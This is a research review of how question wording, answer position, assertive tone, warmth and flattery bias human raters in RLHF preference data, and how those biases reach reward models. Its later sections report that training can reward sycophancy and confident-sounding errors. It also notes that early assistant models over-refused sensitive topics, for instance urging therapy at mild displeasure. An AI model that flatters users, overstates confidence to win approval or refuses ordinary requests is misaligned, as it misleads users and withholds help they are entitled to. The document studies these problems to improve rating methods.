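In the first experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed either points or regret beside each drive, without telling people to use the figure. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of these figures and gave them practice with feedback. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Two follow-ups tested whether training carried over to a new game with a spaceship, and whether the question mattered more in a version of the driving game with tunnels that lead to random places.

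| What changed | People per group (changed / control) | Choices moved towards points? | Choices moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures displayed | 39 and 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, new game | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Question | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |
| Question, random tunnels | 10 / 10 | Not tested | Not significantly |

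The first experiment shows that people use a number when they can see it, but developers can't show it in practice because they are still trying to learn the scores. Training also worked, but the trained groups read different questions from the control group, so training may not account for the whole shift. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people. They also note that the untrained group already judged by something close to regret, which left less room for change.

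Changing the question alone had a small effect. In the tunnel version, a third wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where each drive was likely to lead. It had no significant effect on that, but it unintentionally moved choices significantly towards regret.

Even the one significant result for an intended change of question is weak evidence. The statistical test compared individual judgments, up to 450 in each group, but only nine people in each group made them, so one person who read the question unusually would supply a ninth of the group's judgments. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people who took part in that experiment, mostly for failing a comprehension test or preferring a drive that ended in disaster. Those who remained were probably more attentive than the average recruit.

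These experiments also differ from judging chatbot answers in ways that could make the effect of the question larger or smaller. The participants knew the exact value of everything on the map, but chatbot raters have no exact values for qualities such as tact. When a rater compares two single replies, there are usually no later steps to consider, so the difference between points and regret largely disappears. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for AI systems that work through many steps. A rater could then reasonably judge either the result or the decisions that led to it, and a lucky guess would score well only if the rater judged the result.

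That example also shows that the three questions ask about different qualities, such as immediate outcomes and decision-making, rather than rewording one question. The experiment is evidence that raters respond to the criterion they are given, as a developer would hope. It is weaker evidence on whether two phrasings of the same criterion produce different ratings.

### What "helpful" includes

Published instructions for rating AI answers often differ in their criteria too. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of its responses after each turn, according to *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), a survey of misuse and safeguards.

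*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on AI systems that handle both images and text, defines helpfulness much more narrowly in its instructions to raters. They score it from 0 to 3 and must ignore safety and ethics. Clear, complete instructions for something dangerous can therefore earn a 3, while a simple refusal usually gets a 0. A rater asked only which response is "more helpful" might well prefer the refusal, because she doesn't see helping someone do harm as helpful.

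The two projects could therefore get opposite rankings of the same two answers from the same person, without any framing effect. If a developer merged the two datasets, a reward model trained on them would treat the difference as disagreement between raters.

### Picking the better answer or the worse one

The psychologist Eldar Shafir reported in 1993 that picking the better of two answers doesn't always give the same result as rejecting the worse one, though it should. He described two parents in a custody case. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but also travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When Shafir asked people which parent should get custody, 64% chose B. When he asked a different group which parent should be denied custody, 55% chose B.

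If the two questions were equivalent, these percentages would add up to 100, not 119. Shafir proposed that people look for reasons to choose when they are choosing and for reasons to reject when they are rejecting, and that the parent with more extreme qualities gives them more of both.

The same thing could happen with AI answers. Suppose the long carpet answer has good points worth 3 and bad points worth 2, while the short one has good points worth 1 and no bad ones, so both score 1. If raters looking for the better answer give good points 20% more weight, the long answer scores 3.6 - 2 = 1.6 and the short one 1.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the long answer then has a 60% chance of being picked as better. If raters looking for the worse answer give bad points 20% more weight, the long answer scores 3 - 2.4 = 0.6 and the short one 1, so the long answer has a 60% chance of being picked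 as worse.

However, Shafir's custody result has not held up well. Many Labs 2, a 2018 replication project, repeated the study with nearly 8,000 people and found a small effect in the opposite direction, with the two percentages for the more extreme parent adding up to about 93.

This issue matters in practice because developers have asked raters for the worse answer. For Anthropic's harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reports that early versions of the resulting models gave exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. This problem has little to do with Shafir's effect. The paper attributes it to too much emphasis on harmlessness, and adds that the models never learned what a sophisticated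 reply to a harmful request might be like beyond the first turn. People who keep picking the more harmful reply steer the conversation away from good ones.

A developer could check for Shafir's effect by asking half the raters which answer is better and the other half which is worse. If the percentage of the first group that picks an answer and the percentage of the second group that picks the same answer add up to about 100, the wording of the question made little difference.

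### Two versions of one request

The main evidence on how the wording of the rated material affects ratings comes from a study of harmful requests. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. The prompts are things a user might type, not answers from an AI system.

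Ghafouri and colleagues searched this dataset for prompts with nearly the same meaning. They used a program that converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and kept pairs whose similarity was at least 0.70 out of 1. This gave them seven pairs and 673 cases in which one person had rated both prompts. They judged that three pairs were equivalent and that the other four should get different ratings.

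On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such gaps as constructed preferences, formed from whichever words stood out. The three pairs gave quite different results:

| Subject of the pair | Average rating, first version | Average rating, second version | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
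|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Only the reactor pair shows a shift that raters shared. The two software prompts had almost the same average rating, so the people who rated the first version much higher were balanced by people who did the reverse. If the wording had an effect there, it went in different directions for different people, and averaging over raters would remove most of it.

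The three pairs are also probably not equivalent. One Goldman Sachs prompt is about the degrees that senior executives commonly hold, while the other is about where the chief executive went to college. These are different questions, though equally harmless. In the software pair, one version includes a reassurance that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses. Ghafouri and colleagues treated a similar reassurance in another pair, about self-injury, as a reason to expect a lower rating. In the reactor pair, the stated aim is to "rapidly increase reactivity" in one version and to "maximize reactor power output" in the other. A layperson could easily take the first for sabotage and the second for reckless management.

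Two prompts can have a high similarity score and still differ in substance. Of the seven pairs that passed the threshold, four differed enough for the researchers to expect different ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that one researcher made these judgments. Pairs may also differ because of how Li and colleagues built the dataset. They had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, each at a different level of harm, and kept at most two. If both prompts in a pair came from the same original, the model had written them to differ in harm.

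Even if the paired prompts were perfectly equivalent, measuring the effect of wording would require knowing how often people change their rating of an identical prompt, and nobody in *PluriHarms* rated the same prompt twice. Suppose each rating contains a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of about 15 points, which seems plausible on a 100-point scale. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 21 points, and about 16% of differences exceed 30 points even if wording has no effect. Random error is a much less likely explanation for the 15-point shift in the average for the reactor pair, which 91 people rated. Even if the differences between each person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 35 points, that shift would be about four times its standard error. But this is only one pair, and its two prompts may not mean the same thing.

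Ghafouri and colleagues also report that 240 of the 673 cases (36%) were inconsistent, meaning that the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. This broader count includes the four pairs they expected to differ, and 106 of the gaps were in the direction they considered correct, by the definitions in their appendix. For example, people gave an average of 28 to a question about how a school records grades and 51 to one about the personal details it keeps. This is the largest shift in any of the seven pairs, and it reflects a real difference in what the prompts ask for.

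A small follow-up survey doesn't resolve these doubts. Fifteen people rated two pairs of reworded prompts, and one pair showed a significant shift (p = 0.025). The two shifts averaged 17.7 points, but only two participants (about 13%) had a gap of 15 points or more on either pair. Two people could hardly move the averages that far, even if they went from one end of the scale to the other.

### Which raters count as inconsistent

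Ghafouri and colleagues report that excluding the less consistent raters in *PluriHarms* changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew groups of five raters, some from the full pool and some from only the more consistent half, and compared their verdicts, counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful".

"Consistent" here means that a person's scores were similar within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, so this result has little to do with wording. The researchers sorted the prompts by theme, then divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. They counted a low ratio as consistent.

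But the prompts within a theme are not equally harmful. Suppose five prompts on one theme range from harmless to dangerous. One rater scores them 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which puts them in exactly the right order. The variances are 14 and 800. If random sets of each rater's scores have a variance of 800, dividing by it gives ratios of 0.02 and 1. The second rater made finer distinctions than the first, but her ratio makes her seem to be answering at random.

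The raters with low ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, perhaps partly because people who rate everything on a theme as very harmful have little room to vary. Removing the half with higher ratios would therefore remove the more lenient raters, which alone would change some verdicts. Li and colleagues also filled the dataset with borderline cases, aiming for 64% of prompts in the middle of the intended range of harm, so even a modest change in leniency could push many of their scores over 50.

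The published figure is unclear. The appendix reports that the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters counted, and on another 11 when only the less consistent raters counted. Out of 150 prompts, the first group is 11.3% and the two together are 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both comparisons, unless the researchers used fewer than 150 prompts. Either way, the choice of raters affects borderline verdicts about harm. This doesn't show that the excluded ratings were less genuine, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

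### Who supposedly wrote the answer

People can rate the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it. In two experiments published in 2024, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed 2,280 people medical advice labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI system, or a doctor using AI. The advice was identical, but people rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI. In another 2024 study, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that people who had described a personal experience felt more heard after a reply written by AI than after one written by a person, but less heard when they believed the reply came from AI.

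A rater in a typical RLHF task knows that AI systems wrote both answers. If that lowers her opinion of both equally, the effect cancels out when she compares them. It would not cancel out if she were comparing a human-written answer with an AI-written one, or if the screen named the models and she already had a favourite. Even when the source is hidden, a rater who thinks she recognises AI writing from its style may still mark that answer down.

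## Does one conspicuous quality change how raters judge the others?

A rater may prefer a confident answer because she likes clear instructions, or because its confidence makes her think its facts are right. Her choice is the same either way, so a researcher has to look at how she judged the answer's other qualities to learn her reason.

### Four reasons to prefer a confident answer

Suppose the short carpet answer comes in two versions with the same four steps. One tells the user to blot the stain and rinse it with cold water. The other suggests that blotting might help and that cold water is probably best. Raters could prefer the confident version for any of these reasons:

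- They value clear instructions, and would do so even if they knew that both versions were equally accurate.
- They don't know whether cold water is right, and take the confident tone as a cue that it is instead of looking it up.
- They like the answer overall, and a halo effect raises its other marks.
- Tone is a central attribute, so the same four steps seem efficient in the confident version but careless in the hesitant one.

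A developer has good reason to train on a preference for clear instructions. Training on raters' use of tone as a cue is riskier, because it rewards a model for sounding right when it is wrong. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Marks for other qualities | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Valued quality | Stay the same | The preference survives when raters have the facts |
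| Cue in place of checking | Change where checking takes effort | The change disappears when raters have the facts |
| Halo | Rise or fall with the overall impression | An unrelated improvement, such as a friendly greeting, has the same effect |
| Central attribute | Rise or fall depending on the answer's other qualities | Raters explain the same sentence differently |

A single experiment could cover all four. A researcher would write eight versions of the answer, varying whether it sounds confident or hesitant, whether it wrongly recommends hot water, and whether it opens with a friendly greeting. Each rater would see one version, rate it for correctness and several other qualities, compare it with a fixed competing answer, and then explain a deliberately vague sentence in her own words. Half the raters would also get a verified note giving the right water temperature.

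A study needs wrong answers as well as right ones to show whether a confident tone makes raters more generous or less able to spot mistakes. Suppose raters accept a hesitant answer 80% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. If a confident tone raises these figures to 90% and 60%, raters have become more generous, but they still accept right answers more often than wrong ones by 30 percentage points. If it raises them to 90% and 80%, the gap shrinks to 10 points, and raters have become less able to spot mistakes.

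*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on chatbots' verbal habits, recommends hiding the model's identity from raters and scoring qualities such as readability and faithfulness separately. Separate scores are necessary for studying whether one quality changes how raters judge the others, but a conspicuous quality can still influence all of them.

### Hidden instructions to sound confident

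In the key early experiment, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction about style. One instruction was to give a cautious, defensive and uncertain answer, and another was to give an authoritative, assertive and persuasive one. Two more were to use simple words, as if for a child, and to use complex and technical language. The models produced 1,500 answers in total.

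Raters saw the answers in pairs, without the instructions. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another checked for seven kinds of error, and a third scored assertiveness and complexity. Because the groups were separate, being asked about assertiveness and complexity could not influence the raters who scored quality or checked for errors.

The instructions could also change how many mistakes the models made, so the researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers with an error, excluding refusals. An inconsistency here means that the answer misrepresents something in the user's request.

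| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, raters | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Raters reported factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, although the researchers found only half as many in the cautious ones. If the answers the researchers checked were typical, raters caught at most 9% of the factual errors in assertive answers (2.2 out of 24.6) and at most 57% in cautious ones. These are upper limits because raters may have reported errors that weren't real, which a hesitant tone could easily prompt them to do.

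Complex language did not have the same effect on judgments of fact. Raters reported nearly as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, so sounding like an expert apparently did little to make them trust an answer.

The way Hosking and colleagues combined judgments probably exaggerates the contrast between assertive and cautious answers. In their main procedure, four raters judged each answer and the majority verdict counted, with ties averaged. If individual raters notice 10% of the errors in assertive answers and 30% of those in cautious ones, this procedure would give about 3% and 22%, making a threefold difference look sevenfold.

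The researchers' own error rates also rest on few answers. The percentages match 14 factual errors in 57 assertive answers, 6 in 48 cautious ones and 12 in 59 written without an instruction. The error rate raters reported was lower than the researchers' by 22.3 percentage points for assertive answers, 5.4 for cautious ones and 16.1 for those written without an instruction. The difference between the assertive and cautious shortfalls is only about twice its standard error, and chance could explain the difference between the assertive shortfall and the one without an instruction. The evidence that assertive and cautious answers differ is therefore reasonable, but the evidence that assertiveness makes ordinary answers more misleading is weak.

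### Why raters might have missed the errors

A natural explanation for these results is that raters used tone as a cue when looking for errors. A taste for assertive writing can't explain the results by itself, because the raters were marking errors, not choosing what they liked. The instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair, and median pay of more than £13 an hour implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a rater had to read a prompt and two answers and check each answer for every type of error.

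Raters also overlooked repetition in assertive answers, which they could have noticed without looking anything up. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of these answers, while the raters found it in 1.2%. For answers generated without an instruction, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. A halo effect may be a better explanation here, although 10.5% corresponds to only about six answers.

The style instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. After the researchers excluded refusals, the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction said it knew little about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead.

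The researchers' labels are not strictly unbiased either, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers knew what they were testing and could recognise an assertive answer as easily as the raters could, so they may have checked some answers more carefully than others. Planting a known error in otherwise identical answers would have avoided both problems.

### What the correlation with quality means

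Perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of the effect is unclear, since a good answer may seem more assertive because it is good. Their wording makes this likely, since they asked raters how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and persuasiveness is close to quality.

The hidden instructions are better evidence because the researchers chose them before anyone judged the answers. The assertive instruction raised quality scores slightly, and the cautious one produced the lowest scores of all. Some of that drop is fair, since raters can reasonably mark down an answer for refusing a harmless request.

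### Answers to the wrong prompt

An attention check in an earlier experiment by the same researchers gives more direct evidence of a halo effect. Some pairs contained one answer to the prompt on the screen and one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time.

Raters also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in mismatched answers, even though putting an answer under the wrong prompt doesn't make its claims false or its sentences contradict each other. The instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly formed a poor impression and then expected to find errors.

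A preference for some style doesn't explain this, and it is hard to see how changing the topic would alter what the sentences mean. A rater might reasonably take a misread question as a sign that the model also got its facts wrong. But that doesn't explain the reported self-contradictions, which the rater could check for in the text. Some raters may also have ignored the definitions and marked an irrelevant answer as "wrong" in the everyday sense.

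The halo effect did not extend to every kind of error, since raters did not report more repetition, refusal or bad formatting in mismatched answers. They may therefore rely on their general impression mainly when an error is hard to confirm. Consistent with this, agreement between raters was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The experiment also related the error reports to overall scores from a separate group of raters. A refusal lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. People may care little about accuracy, or the raters who gave the overall scores may seldom have noticed the errors.

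### Does looking for errors change the overall score?

The raters who checked for errors also gave an overall score at the end of the form. In almost every case, these scores correlated more strongly with the reported errors than the scores of raters who had never seen the list of errors. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect, meaning that the checklist made raters give more weight to what was on it.

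The comparison can't establish that the checklist changed how raters weighed errors, because the people who reported the errors also gave the more strongly correlated scores. A rater who mistakes a true statement for a false one reports an error and probably lowers her score too. A rater in the other group who doesn't doubt the statement leaves her score alone. The error reports would then correlate more strongly with the error checkers' scores even if the checklist didn't affect how they weighed errors. Asking half of the error checkers for the overall score before the checklist would separate the two explanations.

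Average scores changed only a little, but the order of the five systems changed. Summaries and other texts written by people ranked third among raters who scored only quality (3.62 out of 5) and last among raters who had checked for errors (3.50). The bottom three scores in the second group were within 0.02 points of each other, so last place means little.

### Assertiveness after RLHF

Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. They compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, to models including Cohere's Command 52B. At the same level of perceived quality, raters found Llama 2's answers more assertive. The researchers suggest that RLHF improved the model's answers but raised their assertiveness even more.

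They call this evidence preliminary, and it is thin. The two models came from different companies and differed in size and training data. Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, though by a different method, so both models had learned from human preferences.

Without a style instruction, Llama 2 could be very unassertive. When asked about sloe gin, it warned that making it at home might be illegal and advised against trying. When instructed to be assertive, it offered to guide the user through making an "exquisite liquor". Its style changed more than Command's, which may reflect how closely Llama 2 follows instructions as much as what raters reward. A fair test would compare copies of one model trained with and without RLHF.

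### Stated confidence and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the confidence and length of a model's answers separately. In their main test of style, 179 people read answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. Each answer was worded as not sure, somewhat sure or sure, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none.

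People thought an answer was more likely to be correct when it was worded more confidently, and also when its explanation was longer. Wording and length therefore affected how accurate people judged the answer to be, not just how much they liked its style. The extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, where guessing would give 50%.

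Most participants lacked the knowledge to judge the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers told those with trivia questions not to look anything up. Participants had little to go on except wording and length, so they seem to have relied on such cues. Raters who can check an answer may rely on them less.

Trusting a confident tone is sensible if confident answers are more likely to be right. In the experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. When they kept only the cases in which wording and internal confidence matched, people's estimates better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Readers were not responding to tone alone, because the low-confidence explanations also contained reasons for doubt. In one, the reason was that two carts that had stuck together might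 move in different directions.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports a related effect in people who were answering questions rather than rating a model. Their confidence in their own answers rose from 0.67 to 0.78 after they saw a model's answer, and from 0.69 to 0.85 in the group that also saw the model's stated confidence. The two groups ended with almost the same accuracy, 69% and 70%, so the stated confidence changed how sure people felt much more than how often they were right.

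The effect of length on overall scores is harder to interpret. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. This is only a preference, and often a reasonable one, since a longer answer may be more complete.

### Warmth and competence

Recent experiments suggest that warmth affects judgments of competence, and the reverse. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, had 58 people, mostly students, talk to chatbots with three levels of warmth and three of competence. Going from the lowest to the highest level had these effects on a seven-point scale:

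| Changed in the chatbot | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.40 |
| Competence | +0.86 | +2.97 |

Each quality mostly changed its own rating, but it also had some effect on the rating of the other. The effect went both ways, which suggests a halo. The raters' judgments could also be partly accurate. The researchers set both qualities with prompts, which affect content as well as tone, and a chatbot that understands the question may really be more considerate than one that doesn't.

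If warmth were a central attribute, as "warm" and "cold" were in Asch's account, its effect should depend on how competent the chatbot was. Kadambi and colleagues found no significant sign of this in ratings of trust or usefulness, but with so few participants, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, kept the content much closer to constant. They had the warm version of a chatbot rewrite its neutral answers to six factual questions, adding emojis, emotional words and an opening that praised the "amazing question". Half of the answers each person saw were wrong. The 199 participants could search the web or ask another chatbot before choosing an option.

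People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. They were choosing the answer they thought was right, for a small payment, so warmth changed their judgment of accuracy rather than revealing a preference for friendliness. Whether they checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on the person, as some checked regardless of the question and others trusted the chatbot by default. If raters differ in the same way, warmth as a cue to accuracy would mostly affect those who rarely check.

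### Flattery and agreement

Flattery, or sycophancy, is harder to classify because it usually changes what an answer says. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 804 people imagine themselves in a personal conflict and read an AI system's reply, which told them they were either in the right (the sycophantic reply) or in the wrong. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that sided either with them or against them.

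In both studies, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher. They also rated the AI system as more dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous, by 6% in the first study and 8% in the second. When describing the system in their own words, they called it objective or fair about as often as people who had received the critical version.

These changed judgments of other attributes may not come from a halo effect. Someone who believes she was in the right has a reason to think an adviser who disagrees is less capable. In the live study, the critical chatbot also had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the difference may come from users penalizing harshness rather than rewarding flattery.

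The study with imagined conflicts also varied how friendly the reply sounded, and friendliness comes closest to being a central attribute. The estimates imply that a friendly tone raised trust in the AI system's morals by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the reply was critical, but lowered it by about 0.2 when the reply was sycophantic. The effect is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference between the two cases is 0.1 to about 1.2 points. Friendliness may seem considerate alongside criticism and insincere alongside praise, but nobody asked the readers how they interpreted the tone.

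In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had two hundred people discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of four versions of the same model: an ordinary one, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to flatter. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark.

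The lower scores for respect and satisfaction show a preference. The lower score for trust might show that people misjudged how reliable the accurate version was, but the researchers measured accuracy in separate tests, and the policy discussions had no correct answers. Naveed and Fain also note that their instructions changed both how much the chatbot agreed and how it spoke, so either change could have lowered the scores.

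*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic, and suggests that moderate validation made the AI system seem more trustworthy and competent. The benefit faded with heavier flattery, and in most conditions the most flattering replies also seemed less warm. A simple liking for praise would not produce this pattern, and people seem to have taken heavy flattery as a reason to doubt the praise.

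Formatting is the least tested of these qualities. Yazan and colleagues added emojis and warmer wording together, and none of these experiments changed only headings, bullet points or bold type.

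## How much of the distortion reaches the trained model?

How much of a rater's bias reaches the reward model depends heavily on whether the bias is tied to an answer's text or to its position on the screen. The model learns from the text of two answers and a label for the one the rater chose. It can learn to favour assertive writing, because assertiveness is in the text, but it can't learn a bias towards the right-hand answer unless one kind of answer usually appeared on the right.

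### One gap, several biases

Suppose a stronger model's answers score 0.5 higher than a weaker model's on the reward model's scale, so they win 62.2% of comparisons when position has no effect. Now suppose raters favor whichever answer comes second by 0.13, about the size of the position effect in the earlier NVIDIA data. The stronger answer then wins 65.2% of the time when it comes second and 59.1% when it comes first. If the order is random, it still wins 62.2% of the time on average, and a Bradley-Terry model without a position term still estimates the gap at about 0.50.

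A bonus of 1.5, somewhat smaller than the one in the code editor, causes more distortion. The stronger answer wins 88.1% of the time when it is shown second and 26.9% when it is shown first. The average is 57.5%, which gives an estimated gap of ln(0.575/0.425), or about 0.30.

| Bias | Random order | Stronger answer always second | Stronger answer always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second place, 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
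| Second place, 1.5 | 0.30 | 2.00 | -1.00 |
| Tone of the stronger answer, 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

If raters always see the stronger model's response second, the whole position effect becomes part of that model's score, and if they always see it first, an effect of 1.5 makes it look like the weaker model. Randomizing the order of the responses prevents both errors.

Random order does not remove the effect in the last row, where raters give the stronger answer an extra 0.13 for sounding assertive, so the reward model learns the full bonus. Balancing the topics may not help either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that raters may favour agreement with whatever view the user expresses. In that case, a dataset with equal numbers of users on both sides of an issue can still teach a reward model to favour agreement.

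### From scores to behaviour

Developers usually train the language model with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard result for the ideal outcome of this training:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/λ)

If a bias raises one answer's reward by Δ relative to another's, the odds that the model gives the first answer rather than the second are multiplied by exp(Δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty.

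In their illustration, which uses invented numbers, a fifth of the judgments come from raters whose working conditions shift their preferences by 15 percentage points. This raises the favoured answer's share of an even split from 50% to 53% and adds 0.12 to the reward gap. The favoured answer's odds then rise by 27% if λ is 0.5, and more than triple if λ is 0.1. Real training may stop well short of the ideal outcome. The same arithmetic applies to any consistent shift, including one towards assertive answers.

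The same formula shows why a position effect is less worrying when answers are shown in random order. Shrinking every reward gap by 40% has the same effect as raising λ by two-thirds, and developers tune λ anyway. The shrinkage isn't perfectly uniform, but the better answer still keeps the higher score. A position effect of 1.5 cuts a gap of 0.5 by 40% but a gap of 4 by only about 20%.

Reward models can also acquire biases that people don't show when tested directly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes pairs of answers that each isolate one suspected bias. The preference model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations of these pairs. A biased reward model is therefore poor evidence that its raters had a bias of the same size.

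### Swapping labels on purpose

To see how much label corruption a reward model can tolerate, Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

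The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. Based on a curve fitted to the results, the smaller model's margin halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped, and the larger model's halves at 32.6%. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

If raters contradict themselves more often, a reward model should be less sure which answer they prefer, so a smaller margin isn't necessarily damage. A model that fitted the swapped labels exactly would lose at least half its margin once 25% of the labels were swapped, so the smaller model's result is roughly as expected. The larger model apparently stayed more confident than its labels justified.

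More worrying, the smaller model reversed its choice on 11% of the test pairs at a 10% swap rate. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong while 5% went from wrong to right. Some of these reversals may have been close calls that would also have changed if Wu had simply retrained the model.

Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. Picking with the uncorrupted model improved this score by 0.335. With half the labels swapped, the gain disappeared, which is unsurprising because labels with a 50% swap rate are coin flips. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from. The comparison favored the uncorrupted model, because it and the scoring model were trained on the same labels.

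When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly disappeared in both models, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. The smaller model's ranking changed on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second.

This result is a little puzzling, because in Bradley-Terry training a reversed label on an obvious pair produces the largest correction. The test is also harsher than it sounds, because Wu reversed every label in the group, while raters with no preference between two close answers would pick the "wrong" one only about half the time. Position effects are strongest on close pairs, so it would be worth repeating the test with only some of their labels reversed.

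For the smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% of labels swapped and 0.29 with 30% swapped, but it fell back to 0.15 with 50% swapped. Wu's headline comparison, from 0.16 to 0.39, mixes two kinds of correlation.

### What random swaps can say about order and framing

For a pair of answers 0.5 apart, it is possible to work out how many random swaps would weaken the raters' preference as much as a given position effect does in random order:

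| Position effect | Equivalent share of labels swapped at random |
|---|---|
| 0.13 (NVIDIA lean) | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 19% |
| 1.8 (code editor) | 25% |

An effect the size of the NVIDIA lean is far below the lowest swap rate Wu tested, while the code editor's effect is in the range where margins halve. But Wu swapped labels in data that already contained errors. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong, based on 63% agreement between raters and researchers. If both groups err equally often and independently, 63% agreement implies an error rate closer to 25%.

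Biases that favour one kind of text differ in effect from random label swaps. Random swaps affect assertive and cautious answers equally, so two equally good answers still split the vote evenly. If raters' preference for assertiveness changed one label in ten, always in the assertive answer's favour, that answer would win 60% of the time, and the reward model would learn a bonus of about 0.41 for assertive tone. Wu's results bound this kind of harm only loosely, because the same number of changed labels can have very different effects.

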